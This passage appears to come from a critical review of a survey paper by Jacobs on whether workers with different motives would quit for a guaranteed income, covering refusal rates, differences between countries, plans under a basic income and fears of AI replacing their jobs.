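Among intrinsic workers, 23% refused every offer, compared with 17% of both social and status-driven workers and 14% of financial workers. This ranking fits the idea that meaning keeps people in their jobs. However, financial workers put pay first, and 14% of them still turned down a fifth more money, so people must have other reasons to refuse. Some may doubt that anyone would honor such a guarantee for decades.

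Others may expect raises that would soon take their salary above the offer. Jacobs tested this by comparing age groups, since young workers usually have the most raises ahead of them. Among workers who accepted an offer, those under 30 settled for an average of 73% of their salary, and those aged 55 or over settled for 78%. Expected raises are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

Some refusals may also come from careless answers. Most of the workers whom Jacobs left out had given all four areas the same score. About 32% of the workers left out refused every offer, a higher share than in any of the four groups, according to a calculation that subtracts those groups from the total. These workers may care deeply about everything in their work, or they may have clicked the same answer throughout, which would also produce a string of refusals. Without the workers Jacobs left out, the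 share who refused is 18% rather than 20%.

Intrinsic workers want modestly more money to leave than financial workers do. After adjusting for income, age, occupation and other traits, Jacobs estimates the difference at 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points of salary, depending on how he treats people who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, that is roughly $2,700 to $3,500 a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This isn't the full value of meaning, because financial workers may find meaning in their jobs too.

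The paper also highlights a bigger gap among people who accepted an offer, where the median was 80% of salary for intrinsic workers and 70% for financial workers. But the offers came in steps of ten percentage points, so any difference between the medians would almost always be at least that large. The averages were 78% and 77%.

Countries differed more in their motives than in their willingness to quit:

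| Country | Intrinsic | Financial | Social | Status | Refused 120% of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 30% | 19% | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| India | 35% | 15% | 22% | 27% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 32% | 24% | 10% | 16% |
| United States | 34% | 38% | 18% | 11% | 18% |

Jacobs suggests that Americans focus on pay because they have a weaker safety net, while Danes are freer to care about other things. This explanation is plausible, but four countries are too few to test it. And although Americans were twice as likely as Danes to put pay first, both groups were equally likely to refuse every offer. India stands out on refusals, but its unusually educated sample may explain part of the difference.

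### Leaving a job is not giving up work

Jacobs asked people whether they would quit their current job if someone guaranteed their income. Most said they would, but many would go on working. He writes at one point that most would "quit work altogether", which the question didn't ask. When he asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, they could choose several activities.

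| Group | Paid work or starting a business | Volunteering or caregiving |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 46% | 57% |
| Financial | 39% | 46% |
| Social | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 55% | 45% |

After weighting by group size, about 46% would look for paid work or start a business, and about half would volunteer or care for others. Some people who would leave their job may therefore expect to find meaning elsewhere. Caring for a parent might give someone a sense of purpose, but she might also do it because nobody else can.

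In the financial group, 79% chose rest, hobbies or travel, which Jacobs describes as functionally retiring. But 39% chose paid work or a business, so at least 18% chose both. With a guaranteed income, many of them would have more free time but keep working.

The plan to keep earning may also help explain why status-driven workers accepted the lowest offers. Among those who accepted any offer, at least half took the first one, 60% of salary. Few people could comfortably lose 40% of their pay, but the offer is attractive to someone who expects to find another job and collect both incomes. Status-driven workers were also the most confident of finding a comparable job.

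People's answers depend on the terms of the offer. Monash University's *Guaranteed basic income from the perspective of self‐determination theory* describes a 2017 report in which only 3% of Europeans said they would quit without looking for another job if they received an unconditional basic income, though 53% thought other people would stop working. They could have kept this income while working, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to quit to get the money.

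*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people without traditional jobs, reports that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the winners made a real choice. It suggests that many people want some work in their lives, but not that they would turn down a salary's worth of money to keep a particular job. Chan and colleagues also work at Google DeepMind, and Jacobs thanks Chan for her help, so the two papers are not fully independent.

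Jacobs acknowledges that people may act differently from their survey answers when a decision has consequences. Respondents may overstate their loyalty to a job when refusing an offer has no consequences for them. They could also underestimate how much they would miss their colleagues after six months at home.

Even accurate answers about quitting would not show how people would feel if they lost their jobs to AI. Chan and colleagues found that retired people generally have high wellbeing if they chose to stop working, while losing a job against their will harms people's life satisfaction and mental health. Someone who would happily accept 80% of her salary to leave might still suffer if her employer replaced her with AI and the government paid her the same amount.

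### What workers expect from AI

About 37% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. The share was 40% in white-collar jobs and 29% in manual and service jobs. Social and status-driven workers were the most concerned about their own jobs, while financial workers were the most pessimistic about AI's effects on society. Workers from India made up over a third of the status-driven group but only a seventh of the financial group, which may explain part of this pattern.

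Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a lower income in exchange for quitting. For each standard deviation increase in the perceived likelihood of replacement, the income they wanted fell by 2.1 percentage points of salary among financially motivated workers, 3.4 among intrinsically motivated workers and 4.0 among socially motivated workers.

Gans's model would predict this. If the analyst finds less meaning in her report once she believes that AI could write it, a smaller payment should be enough to make her leave, and the change should be greatest for people who care most about meaning. But a simpler explanation for the overall pattern is that someone who expects to lose her salary within ten years has good reason to take a smaller guaranteed income. Jacobs also notes that pessimistic people may both expect the worst from AI and accept less.

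The survey measures attachment to whole jobs, while AI often takes over only some of the tasks. An analyst might refuse every offer because she likes her colleagues, but be delighted to have AI write her monthly report. Another might be ready to quit for 80% of her salary, but want to keep doing the analysis herself while she stays because it is the only part of the job she enjoys.
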